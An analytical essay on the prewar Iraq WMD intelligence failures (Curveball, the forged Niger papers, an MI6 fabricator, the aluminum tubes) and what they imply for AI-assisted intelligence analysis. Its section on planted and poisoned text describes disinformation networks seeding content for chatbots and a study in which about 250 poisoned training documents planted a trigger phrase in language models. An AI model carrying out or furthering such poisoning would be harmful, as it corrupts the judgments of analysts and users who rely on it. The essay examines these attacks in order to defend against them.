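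After Vice President Cheney asked for more information, the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger in February 2002. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract and would have known of one. But he also recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he had taken to mean uranium. His recollection could support a suspicion that Iraq was interested, but not a claim that it had signed an agreement. The agencies mentioned the Niger report in the October estimate, though only the Energy Department relied on it to conclude that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

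On October 9, 2002, days after the agencies published the estimate, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents that included papers on the alleged agreement. The State Department passed them to CIA officers, who neither kept copies nor sent any to headquarters, because the papers had already gone to Washington through the embassy. That month the State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, told the other agencies that it seriously doubted the documents were authentic. WINPAC did not obtain copies until months later. In mid-January 2003, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for evidence of a nuclear program apart from the aluminum tubes, WINPAC cited the attempts to buy African uranium and did not mention INR's doubts. President Bush made the uranium claim in his State of the Union address on January 28, attributing it to the British government.

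The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, recognized the forgery as soon as it reviewed the papers. According to *Case Study*, it found forged signatures, misspelled words, wrong official titles and a reference to an outdated law. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA then examined the papers, agreed with the IAEA, and recalled the three original reports in April 2003, after the invasion had begun.

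### A British source "on trial"

Britain had its own unproven source in September 2002. On September 11, while officials were drafting the government's dossier, MI6's chief, Sir Richard Dearlove, told the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee that his service was close to a "significant breakthrough". The source offered "phenomenal access" to Iraq's chemical and biological programs, according to the BBC's *Chilcot report*. MI6 sent its most senior readers two reports, on September 11 and 23, that Iraq had accelerated production of chemical and biological agents. It attributed them to "a new source on trial with direct access".

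That description combined a warning with an endorsement of a man MI6 had not met. The source claimed to be passing on information from a sub-source, who was supposed to have the access. The Independent reports that Dearlove warned Tony Blair that the source was unproven. Yet when Foreign Secretary Jack Straw asked on September 27 whether the source was genuine, Dearlove said yes, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* (2016).

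CIA analysts had at least tested whether Curveball's trucks could work, but MI6 never showed the report of September 11 to the Defence Ministry's technical experts in the Defence Intelligence Staff, because it wanted to protect the source. The Iraq Inquiry recounts Lord Butler's finding that the report nevertheless played a major role in persuading the JIC that earlier reports of Iraqi chemical and biological production were right. An MI6 officer later attributed the service's confidence to "wishful thinking" and said MI6 had marketed the intelligence before fully validating it.

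The report of September 23 described chemical agent in glass containers. In early October, other readers told MI6 that chemical munitions did not typically use glass and that a popular film, *The Rock*, had inaccurately shown nerve agent in glass beads. They added that Iraq had struggled in the 1980s to obtain a key ingredient for soman, a nerve agent. MI6 recognized the resemblance to the film but replied that glass containers had sometimes been used before. It said it would pursue the matter when the source delivered the further material he had promised.

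He never delivered it. By December MI6 officers were asking whether he had invented his dealings with the sub-source, and by February 2003 they were describing him in their notes as a liar. The service nonetheless reissued the reports in April, now mentioning the resemblance to *The Rock* but saying it had "no reason to dismiss the bulk of this material", according to the Iraq Inquiry. MI6 finally met the supposed sub-source in June, and he denied having supplied any of it. The service concluded that its source had lied from the outset and withdrew the reports in July.

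Another British source shows why a good record is not enough either. He was one of two sources who together produced about two thirds of the intelligence reports that MI6 circulated in 2002, and he had reported accurately on some important subjects. But Butler found, and the Iraq Inquiry repeats, that on chemical and biological weapons he could only pass on what he heard from well-placed contacts in Baghdad. His reliability needed to be assessed separately for each subject because his access varied.

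### How language models judge a source

An AI analyst is in much the same position as WINPAC was. It reads what others have written and cannot meet the source, so it too is likely to judge him by the text of his reports. Experiments suggest that models often give weight to the wrong features of a text.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) measured which features of a web page sway language models by giving them contentious questions along with real pages that supported opposite answers. A page's relevance to the question had a large effect, while features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little. Curveball's claims would have scored well on relevance, because they directly addressed the question that the agencies most wanted answered. The models tested are now several generations old, so the results show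 how the problem began but don't establish how large it is today.

More recent work finds that models do pay attention to a stated source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models conflicting claims attributed to different sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. This preference is sensible for everyday questions but could seriously mislead a model assessing intelligence reports. Curveball's claims reached analysts in DIA reports, and the Niger claim came from a foreign government's service. A model that favors institutions might give both claims more credit than it would give an anonymous defector or an unsigned contract. They also found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference, which is worrying because Curveball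 alone was the source of almost 100 reports.

Labels can also distort a model's judgment when they carry no information about a source's access. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, asked four models to assess the same texts with and without a named author. The models agreed closely with one another when no author was named, but they agreed less with a text when it was attributed to a Chinese author. An agency that gives its model details about a source may therefore get a prejudice about nationality instead of a better assessment of what the source could have seen.

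None of these experiments used debriefings of human sources or tested whether a model would detect that a witness never explained how he knew something. Researchers could test this fairly simply by writing pairs of equally detailed accounts, one from someone who saw the events and one from someone who heard about them, and checking whether the model treats them differently. A model might do well if an agency instructed it to sort every claim by whether the source saw, heard or inferred it. Sorting the claims in Curveball's interview transcripts this way could have revealed how little he claimed to have witnessed. The same method could have missed this in the DIA's summaries, because the distinction may already have been lost.

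### Planted and poisoned text

Curveball had to persuade a German case officer before his story could reach Washington, but someone who wants to mislead an AI analyst that reads the open web can publish false claims there without persuading anyone first.

The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories the network had spread and found that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that only about 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent cited the network, mainly on subjects that better sources had barely covered. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions, since NewsGuard had selected stories that the network was promoting.

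The lower figure is reassuring for general users but less so for intelligence agencies, which often ask about subjects with few good sources, such as a secret weapons program in a closed country. A handful of planted pages might be most of what a model finds on such a subject.

An adversary could also try to corrupt the data developers use to train a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) inserted documents into training data that taught models to produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model tested, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much data as the smallest. This undermines the assumption that a bigger training set dilutes the poison. But the largest model tested was still small by the standards of 2026, and gibberish is easy to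 notice. The experiment did not show that an adversary could subtly bias a leading model's assessments toward finding a weapons program.

Agencies can limit the first danger by keeping a model off the open web and giving it only their own reports. This helps less than it seems to, because Curveball's claims and the forged Niger documents both arrived through official channels.

### What machine checks could have caught

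Computers could have helped most with the Niger papers. Ordinary calendar software can show that July 7, 2000 was a Friday. With suitable reference material, a program could also have checked the officials' titles against lists of who held office, looked up the law the agreement cited, and compared the letterhead and stamps with genuine examples. None of these checks requires a model to assess whether Iraq wanted uranium. An agency could run them on every document as it arrives, including those no analyst has time for.

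CIA officers in Rome kept no copies of the documents, so software at headquarters could not have checked them until WINPAC obtained them months later. An automatic check would have saved time only if the agency had also required its officers to send in every document behind an important claim.

For the other two sources, a machine would mostly have repeated warnings that people had already given. A language model might well have recognized the glass beads from *The Rock*, but a human reader recognized them within weeks. Software might have compared Curveball's truck route with the satellite images, but two foreign services had already done that. The agencies lacked a rule that somebody had to resolve such a contradiction before anyone used the report again.

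Better forgeries will also make these checks less useful. A forger with a current language model can get the weekday, the titles and the legal reference right, so passing the checks is only weak evidence that a document is genuine. Agencies should treat a failed check as a strong reason to doubt a document. If it passes, they should still find out where it came from and whether the person who supplied it could have had access to the original.

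## How one source came to look like many

In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies attributed their judgment about mobile biological weapons plants to "multiple sensitive sources". Four people had reported on such plants. Curveball supplied almost 100 reports, and the other three supplied one each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of those three a fabricator in May 2002.

A second source corroborates a claim only if that source learned of it without relying on the first. Corroboration is false when analysts count reports as independent support even though the reports share an origin or are unreliable. Analysts made both mistakes with the mobile plants, and they could make both again if many of them rely on one AI model.

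### The three other sources

*Case Study* gives the history of each source's reporting.

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | Claim | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100, from 2000 to 2001 | Iraq had several mobile units, and one had made agent since 1997 | The CIA recalled his reporting in May 2004 |
| Another asylum seeker | One, in June 2001 | Iraq had transportable plants | He recanted in October 2003, but nobody recalled or corrected the report |
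| A source from the Iraqi National Congress | One, in 2002 | Iraq decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories | The DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
| A fourth source | One | Iraq had fermentation units on trucks and railway cars | The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of either |

The other asylum seeker said Iraq was filling warheads with biological agent at a transportable plant near Baghdad. Satellite images of the site did not show the plant, but analysts kept counting his report as support for Curveball's. After the war he flatly contradicted his own report. CIA analysts asked the DIA's human intelligence unit, Defense HUMINT, to find out why, but it gave them no further information.

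Washington representatives of the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam, brought their source to the DIA. A foreign service and the CIA's Directorate of Operations soon judged that he was inventing his account. Defense HUMINT issued a warning about him but did not recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July 2002. His story also did not fit well with Curveball's, which dated the start of the program to 1995.

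The commission's public report discloses little about the fourth source, though analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's weapons center, cited him as a reason to trust Curveball.

The commission found no evidence that the exile group had directed Curveball, and it did not report that any of the four sources copied another. The sources may have picked up the same idea. UN inspectors had long speculated about mobile germ factories, and people who wanted asylum or an invasion had reason to confirm Western officials' fears.

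In July 2002 the CIA told senior policymakers that Iraq had transportable plants "according to defectors". The plural was accurate, but it hid that nearly all the information came from one man, Curveball. Even senior CIA officers misunderstood this. The head of the division that dealt with the German service heard in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. He thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed other reporting supported the judgment.

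### Evidence that only seemed to confirm the story

In December 2002 an aide to the CIA's deputy director drafted a memorandum on why the agencies believed Curveball. Besides the technical detail of his reports, he listed four kinds of support:

- Technical intelligence confirmed that buildings Curveball described existed and were laid out as he said. A CIA operations officer had objected that this showed only that he had been there, and not that he knew of any weapons work.
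- UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation". This evidence did not come from Curveball, but it showed interest in the idea and not that Iraq had built anything.
- American contractors had replicated the design he described. The aide added in brackets: "it works".
- Another émigré, apparently the asylum seeker who later recanted, had reported that Iraq loaded munitions from a mobile plant.

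The contractors' test could have discredited Curveball if the design had failed, but it could not confirm that the machine existed, because a competent engineer can describe a workable machine that nobody has built. It is also unclear what the contractors did. Milton Leitenberg, a bioweapons expert at the University of Maryland, asked in 2006 what they had replicated and whether they had produced any biological agent, according to the Federation of American Scientists note *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*

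The aide also wrote that several foreign services had judged Curveball credible. At a meeting in 2001, all the services there had called his core reporting reliable. They were all judging the same man's account, though their agreement looked like a series of second opinions. Britain's agreement with the United States also rested partly on his reports, which MI6 received too. In October 2004, a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that MI6 had formally withdrawn a liaison service's reporting on Iraqi production of biological agent, which Lord Butler's review had found seriously flawed (Symons, 2004).

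Repetition also made one source look like many. Curveball's reports came out about once a week on average for 21 months. The commission read the Iraq articles in the President's Daily Brief and warned that a "daily drumbeat" of reports on one topic feels like confirmation even when they all come from one source. The articles were short and had attention-grabbing headlines, which left little room to tell the president that a new report came from the same source as an earlier one.

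### What 100 reports from one man are worth

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a source is honest with probability r. An honest source reports weapons only when they exist, while a dishonest one reports them whether or not they exist.

The source is certain to report the weapons if they exist. If they do not, he reports them only if he is dishonest, which has probability 1 − r. A report is therefore 1/(1 − r) times as likely if the weapons exist as if they do not, so it multiplies the odds that they exist by that factor.

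Suppose an analyst starts with a 40 percent probability that Iraq has the weapons, or odds of 2 to 3. If r is 0.7, one report multiplies the odds by 3.3 and raises the probability to 69 percent. Further reports from the same man, however many, add nothing. If the weapons exist, he will keep reporting them, and if they do not, his first report already showed that he is dishonest, so he will still keep reporting them.

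| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability of weapons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40% |
| One source, r = 0.7 | 3.3 | 69% |
| 100 reports from that source | 3.3 | 69% |
| Four independent sources, each with r = 0.7 | 123 | 98.8% |
| One source, r = 0.3 | 1.4 | 49% |
| One known fabricator, r = 0 | 1 | 40% |

An analyst who mistook just three of the man's reports for independent evidence would arrive at a probability of 96 percent. That would justify the "high confidence" that the agencies expressed about biological weapons, but 69 percent would not. If warnings about the source then lowered r to 0.3, the probability would fall to 49 percent, barely above the analyst's starting estimate.

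The calculation omits honest mistakes, which would weaken the evidence further. It also omits a benefit of having many reports, since each gives investigators another chance to catch a liar. Satellite images, for example, contradicted Curveball's description of the trucks' route. But this helps only if analysts lower their trust in the source when a check fails, and WINPAC's analysts did not.

### When the shared source is a model

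Suppose analysts at four agencies each ask the same AI model whether a set of intercepts points to a weapons program, and all four get the answer yes. Their agreement is worth little more than one answer, as was the foreign services' agreement about Curveball. This could be harder to notice than in 2002, because each analyst would put the answer in her own words and might believe it was her own judgment. The State Department's intelligence bureau could dissent on Iraq's nuclear program because its analysts had weighed the evidence separately. They might have been less likely to dissent if they and the CIA had started from the same model's draft.

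Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of multiple-choice results, covering 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set, with 349 models and more answer options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies.

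*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. The researchers compared each model with others of similar ability from different developers, and the more capable models made more similar mistakes. When nine models graded the answers of others, they favored models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This is a problem for the CIA's plan to have AI check drafts against the agency's standards, because a checker similar to the model that wrote the draft may approve mistakes it would have made itself.

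Two studies from 2026 estimate how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. They use error correlation, which is 0 when two models' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when both models always fail on the same questions. A panel of n models with an average error correlation of ρ provides about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Analysts answer a similar question when they decide whether a report supports a claim. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. More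 elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o, but newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. Five small, openly available models, each run with two styles of prompt, gave ten sets of answers that were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were far more accurate, at 92 percent on average, but their error correlation was 0.56, so their three sets of answers were worth only 1.4 independent ones. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of models with errors this correlated would be worth fewer than two.

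These figures need some caution. Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, and the three leading models together were 93 percent accurate. Some of their shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. When models are right 92 percent of the time, a few wrong answers in the key would make up a large part of their apparent errors. The researchers found that faulty labels had little effect, but they reported that check only for the small models.

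No one appears to have measured how strongly AI models' errors correlate on intelligence questions. The correlation could well be higher there, because the models learn from largely the same public record. If that record is wrong about a closed country, as most of it was about Iraq in 2002, the models may all learn the same mistake.

Human analysts share errors too, as the estimate shows. Kohli estimated that panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people, roughly twice the figure for the models. But those annotators were not colleagues who had trained together and read the same files, so the comparison probably overstates how independent an intelligence agency's analysts are. Agencies have reason to worry about replacing separate human judgments with separate models, but the evidence does not show that models are more alike than the analysts in one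 CIA office.

### Repeated and recycled text

Repetition can mislead even a single model if the model treats copies of a report as confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested this with 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could judge the claims only from the reports in front of them. The table shows how often they accepted the claims.

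| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | The same three, with a note that they are rewrites of one story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 36% |

Two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies as strong confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at using information about origins. When told in a note that identical reports were reprints of one wire story, it accepted none of the claims. Without a note, it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. This second result is more relevant to intelligence work, because Curveball told one story in many installments rather than filing the same report repeatedly. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

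Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim could make models prefer a less credible source, but they reduced the effect by up to 79 percent with further training. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reports that giving models up to five copies of a document, or paraphrases of it, mostly left the accuracy of their answers unchanged. The two findings are compatible, because the second experiment measured whether answers were correct, not whether models accepted an unverified claim.

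AI systems can also make one source look like several. Suppose an analyst has a model summarize a defector's report and files the summary. Months later, a colleague's model finds both documents and cites them as two reports. The requirement to label AI-generated material would not help much unless the label also identified the original report.

Search software could make this worse. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes how systems trained to rank documents can come to favor AI-written text. The relevant passages in their training examples tend to be more fluent and predictable than the irrelevant ones, and AI text often has the same qualities. A search might then list an AI summary above the report it summarizes.

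Analysts who use public sources already face this problem. Metales and colleagues linked about one in five of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy at another outlet, and they consider this a lower bound. Their software detected 92 percent of reprints that they had edited the way newspapers edit wire stories, but none of the articles that three language models had reworded. An adversary could use such rewrites to make one planted story look like the work of many reporters.

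### Why a second vendor is not a second opinion

The CIA wants to buy AI from several companies. In his April 2026 speech, deputy director Michael Ellis said that the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, according to Defense One. He did not name Anthropic, but earlier that year the company had refused to lift restrictions on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products, and the company went to court.

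Using several vendors does protect against that, and against one company's outage or faulty update, but it protects much less against shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs each combined models from two different companies. If the CIA tells a policymaker that three companies' models agree, she may think she has three independent opinions when she has little more than one.

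Mixing strong models with weak ones adds more independent evidence. The error correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent models, up from 1.9. But the small models are wrong much more often. On one set of questions, the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models from different companies, and on another it was somewhat more accurate. An agency could treat a weak model's disagreement as a reason to look at the evidence again, without giving that model an equal vote.

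An agency should test models on past intelligence questions whose answers it now knows before it treats agreement between them as evidence. It would have to choose cases that are not public, because the models were probably trained on accounts of the famous cases, including Iraq.

### What software can trace and merge

Computers are better than people at tracking where reports come from, which is a good reply to much of this. An agency can have software group the reports that share an origin and give the model only one from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this with false claims that they inserted among 15,084 real news articles. Without grouping, phi4 accepted roughly 60 percent of the false claims. Grouping reduced that to 9 percent for copies, 14 percent for rewrites and 34 percent for rewrites with invented details. It also reduced the share of true claims that phi4 accepted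 by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved about as much on false claims, but the share of true claims it accepted fell by 10 points.

To catch the rewrites, the researchers used a second test that checks whether a later report names people, places or organizations that the earlier one did not. The test separated AI rewrites from independent reports very well, but it recognized only 17 percent of the ordinary news stories that shared a source with another story. It also cannot detect people who agree on a lie and tell it separately.

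Agencies can trace reports to a common source more easily than newspapers can, because the unit that distributes a report usually knows where it came from. Defense HUMINT knew, without comparing texts, that almost 100 of its reports came from Curveball. But analysts could not always tell the source from the report itself, and in 2005 the commission found that the agencies still had no electronic system for tracking the sources behind their finished papers. With such a system, software without AI could have printed a clear note beside the judgment on mobile plants: four human sources, about 97 percent of the reports from one of them, and one source declared a fabricator.

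But counting the sources correctly would not have been enough. In the illustrative calculation, removing the known fabricator leaves three sources. If each is independent and has a 70 percent chance of being honest, the probability of weapons is still 96 percent. It falls to 66 percent only if someone investigates the three and lowers the estimated chance that each is honest to 30 percent. Software can group Curveball's 100 reports under one source, but collectors have to find out whether he and the others were telling the truth.

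## How an assumption became immune to evidence

CIA analysts trusted Curveball partly because his story matched what they already expected. By 2002 most of them took it for granted that Iraq was hiding weapons. According to *Case Study*, this began as a reasonable hypothesis that "hardened into a presumption", after which analysts in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. Contrary evidence could then do almost nothing to change their conclusion.

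### From hypothesis to presumption

The agencies' previous big mistake about Iraq had been to underestimate its weapons programs. In November 1990 they estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated program. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. Before the war they had also thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agent. In 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted to making about 30,000 liters and loading some of it into bombs and missile warheads.

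Analysts learned from this not to be reassured by a lack of evidence about Iraq. But through the 1990s they still distinguished what they suspected from what they knew. In 1997 the agencies' joint committee of nuclear experts wrote that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb, and that there was no firm evidence it had started. UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. The committee noted in 1999 that Iraq now had more opportunity for secret research, which was true but did not show that Iraq had done any. As late as December 2000, the agencies wrote that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear program.

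The agencies had relied heavily on the inspectors for information. After the inspectors left, the agencies had no human source inside Iraq reporting on its weapons programs, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). Analysts had to make do with satellite pictures, fragmentary information about purchases, and people who had left the country. Poorer information should have made them less certain, but they expected Iraq to resume work once the inspectors were gone and took ambiguous signs as evidence that it had. The committee thought the agencies' failure to detect the September 11 plot had probably strengthened this bias.

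The assumption also influenced what the agencies collected. They instructed human intelligence collectors to find out how much Iraq was producing and where it hid its stocks, but not whether it had any. Analysts and collectors assumed that sources who denied the programs were lying or ignorant, and they valued sources who reported weapons. Collection run this way will mostly produce reports that confirm the assumption, whether or not it is true.

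Even when the agencies admitted uncertainty in the October 2002 estimate, they often allowed only for the possibility that they were underestimating Iraq's weapons effort. They wrote that they were probably seeing only part of it because Iraq was hiding the rest, and did not mention that there might be little to find.

The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington think tank, disputed this account of gradual hardening. It argued that unclassified US assessments had been fairly reasonable until the October estimate. Its *Intelligence Failures* (2004) said the shift suggested, but did not prove, undue influence on the agencies. The classified record supports the gradual account for biological weapons, where concern grew from 2000, and for nuclear weapons, where the CIA's view changed in 2001. Carnegie's account fits chemical weapons better, since the agencies sharply raised their stockpile estimate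 in 2002.

### What the aluminum tubes could show

The CIA changed its view of the nuclear program mainly because of the aluminum tubes. They are a good test of the agencies' reasoning because anyone could measure them. Each was 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick, and was made of a high-strength alloy called 7075-T6. According to a foreign intelligence service, Iraq was trying to buy 114,000 of them in August 2002.

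A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas inside a tube called a rotor. The heavier atoms move toward the wall, and operators draw off gas slightly richer in the lighter atoms a bomb needs. The rotor must be strong enough to withstand very high speeds, and a rocket's motor casing must be strong and light, so high-strength aluminum suits both uses.

All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in a centrifuge if Iraq modified them. The CIA reported this consensus to policymakers, and many analysts there and at the DIA took it as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. But to work out what Iraq wanted the tubes for, they had to compare how well the tubes fitted each use.

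The aluminum tubes exactly fitted Iraq's Nasser 81 artillery rocket, a copy of an Italian rocket called the Medusa. In 1996 Iraq had told the IAEA that it was using tubes of the same alloy and dimensions in the rocket. Inspectors had found more than 66,000 such tubes at an Iraqi factory.

The tubes were much less suitable for centrifuges. Before the Gulf War, Iraq had built a prototype centrifuge with German help that could enrich four to five times as much uranium as one made from these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, yet it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country trying to acquire the bomb had ever operated that many centrifuges.

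CIA analysts replied that Iraq would build the centrifuges it could rather than the best ones, and that old designs with thick aluminum rotors were the only ones it had built without extensive foreign help. Energy Department specialists answered that one of those designs, the Beams centrifuge, had never worked beyond a pilot plant. The commission considered the argument over centrifuges fairly close, but found the CIA and DIA simply wrong about the rockets.

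### How every fact became support

The CIA and DIA had an explanation for each feature of the purchase. The table compares their explanations with other information from the two inquiries, some of which became available only after the estimate.

| Fact about the tubes | How the CIA and DIA interpreted it | What pointed the other way |
|---|---|---|
| High-strength alloy | Costlier than a rocket needs | Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries use it in rockets |
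| Very precise specifications | Too strict for rockets | Iraq's earlier centrifuges had stricter ones, and inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when copying a design |
| Price of up to $17.50 each | A sign of high priority | A US manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |
| Purchases through intermediaries | An attempt to hide a nuclear use | Iraq also used front companies to import harmless goods |
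| Saddam's personal interest | A national priority | The claim came from one liaison report, and two CIA officers disagreed about what the service had told them |
| Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets | A cover story | Iraq had declared the same tubes for rockets in 1996 |

The last row shows most clearly how the assumption became immune to evidence. Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets whether or not it was lying, so the statement should not have changed anyone's mind. Analysts counted it as evidence of deception and therefore of a nuclear program. In one memorandum to senior officials, the CIA suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports about the agencies' disagreement over the tubes. By that reasoning, analysts could use the fact that some agencies disagreed to help dismiss evidence that those agencies were right.

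Rockets could have been a cover story, since Iraq had hidden a nuclear program before. But the former head of Iraq's enrichment program said after the war that they would have been a poor one, because Iraq had trouble importing goods of any kind.

### The checks that failed

The CIA consulted the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons. The center thought Iraq was highly unlikely to want the tubes for rockets, which made the CIA more confident in its own view. But the center's two main rocket analysts told investigators that they did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. One of the analysts had heard about the Energy Department's position only from the CIA and DIA, which opposed it.

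A CIA officer proposed obtaining the Medusa's specifications, which would have helped to settle the tubes' purpose. According to *Case Study*, the CIA refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The agency's centrifuge analyst, however, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had twice tried to get information from the foreign government and received none. Whichever account is right, neither the CIA nor the DIA had the specifications until well after the invasion.

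The same analyst had a reason to discount Iraq's 1996 declaration. He believed IAEA tests had shown that the older tubes were not high-strength aluminum. The inspectors had actually tested different tubes from the same factory. When they later tested the right ones, they found the alloy Iraq had declared. The US government learned this in February 2003, a month before the invasion.

The CIA also organized its own tests badly. It did not invite the Energy Department's experts, and a CIA analyst explained to the Senate committee that "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". In the first test, a contractor spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute, which the agencies described in the estimate as a rough indication that the tube would work. Further tests in January 2003 seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors had not distinguished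 tube failures from equipment failures, and the contractors issued a correction that the agency took as proof the tubes could reach 90,000. The Energy Department was not persuaded. The CIA's objection may have been sound, but an agency that looks for faults mainly in results it dislikes will end up with the results it wanted.

That month CIA analysts also asked Pentagon rocket engineers about the tubes. The engineers said the tubes were more precise than necessary but perfectly usable. One told the Senate committee that he had expected to be asked for an objective opinion but thought the analyst "had an agenda".

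The Energy Department's own position shows how strong the assumption was. Even setting aside the tubes, the department believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It cited attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, efforts to keep nuclear scientists together, activity at suspect sites and the reports about African uranium. The commission found this evidence flimsy. Nobody had shown that Iraq obtained the equipment, and the department conceded that there was no evidence the magnets were for nuclear work. The agencies also mistakenly wrote in the estimate that many workers at the planned magnet factory had come from Iraq's centrifuge program, when they had worked on a different enrichment method.

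So the agency that rejected the main evidence still held to the conclusion. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, rejected both. CIA analysts eventually accepted that the tubes were most likely for rockets, but by March 2005 the CIA had not published a reassessment.

### Inspectors find no program

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By the time they left on March 17, 2003, the UN's biological, chemical and missile team had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found no active chemical or biological program, and the IAEA found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear work.

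In the estimate, the agencies had named the Amiriyah Serum and Vaccine Institute as a plant for biological agents, but the inspectors found no evidence of such work there. US analysts attributed this to Iraqi deception and the inspectors' inexperience.

The CIA's best argument about the tubes was their unusual precision, but the IAEA had an answer to that too. An engineer on the rocket program told its inspectors that his ministry had ordered improvements without major changes to the design. Iraq already had the other parts, so he tightened the tubes' specifications. The inspectors checked his account by following the approvals through the ministry's files, and found that each change matched a later request to suppliers. The CIA responded with reports suggesting that Iraq was fooling the IAEA.

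Britain had given the inspectors about 30 pieces of intelligence covering 19 sites. They visited seven of these sites and examined two others in part or with radar. They found engines for prohibited missiles at one and documents from 1991 on the old nuclear program at another. Elsewhere they found more than 70 prohibited missiles and supervised their destruction. This showed that the inspectors could find prohibited weapons when Iraq had them. A missile is easier to find than a vial of anthrax, but this success should have made it harder to dismiss their other results as incompetence.

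The inspections did not prove that Iraq had no weapons. Hans Blix, the head of the UN team, told the Security Council in early 2003 that 10,000 liters of anthrax might still exist. The results were still a good reason to re-evaluate the evidence, but neither the British government nor its agencies formally did so. The Joint Intelligence Committee produced an initial assessment of Iraq's nearly 12,000-page declaration of its weapons programs on December 18, 2002, and never wrote another.

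### What a failed search is worth

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the Iraq failure for the government, complains in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that both intelligence agencies and their critics tend to ignore what they could learn from missing evidence. He wanted analysts to ask what they should expect to see if their argument were correct.

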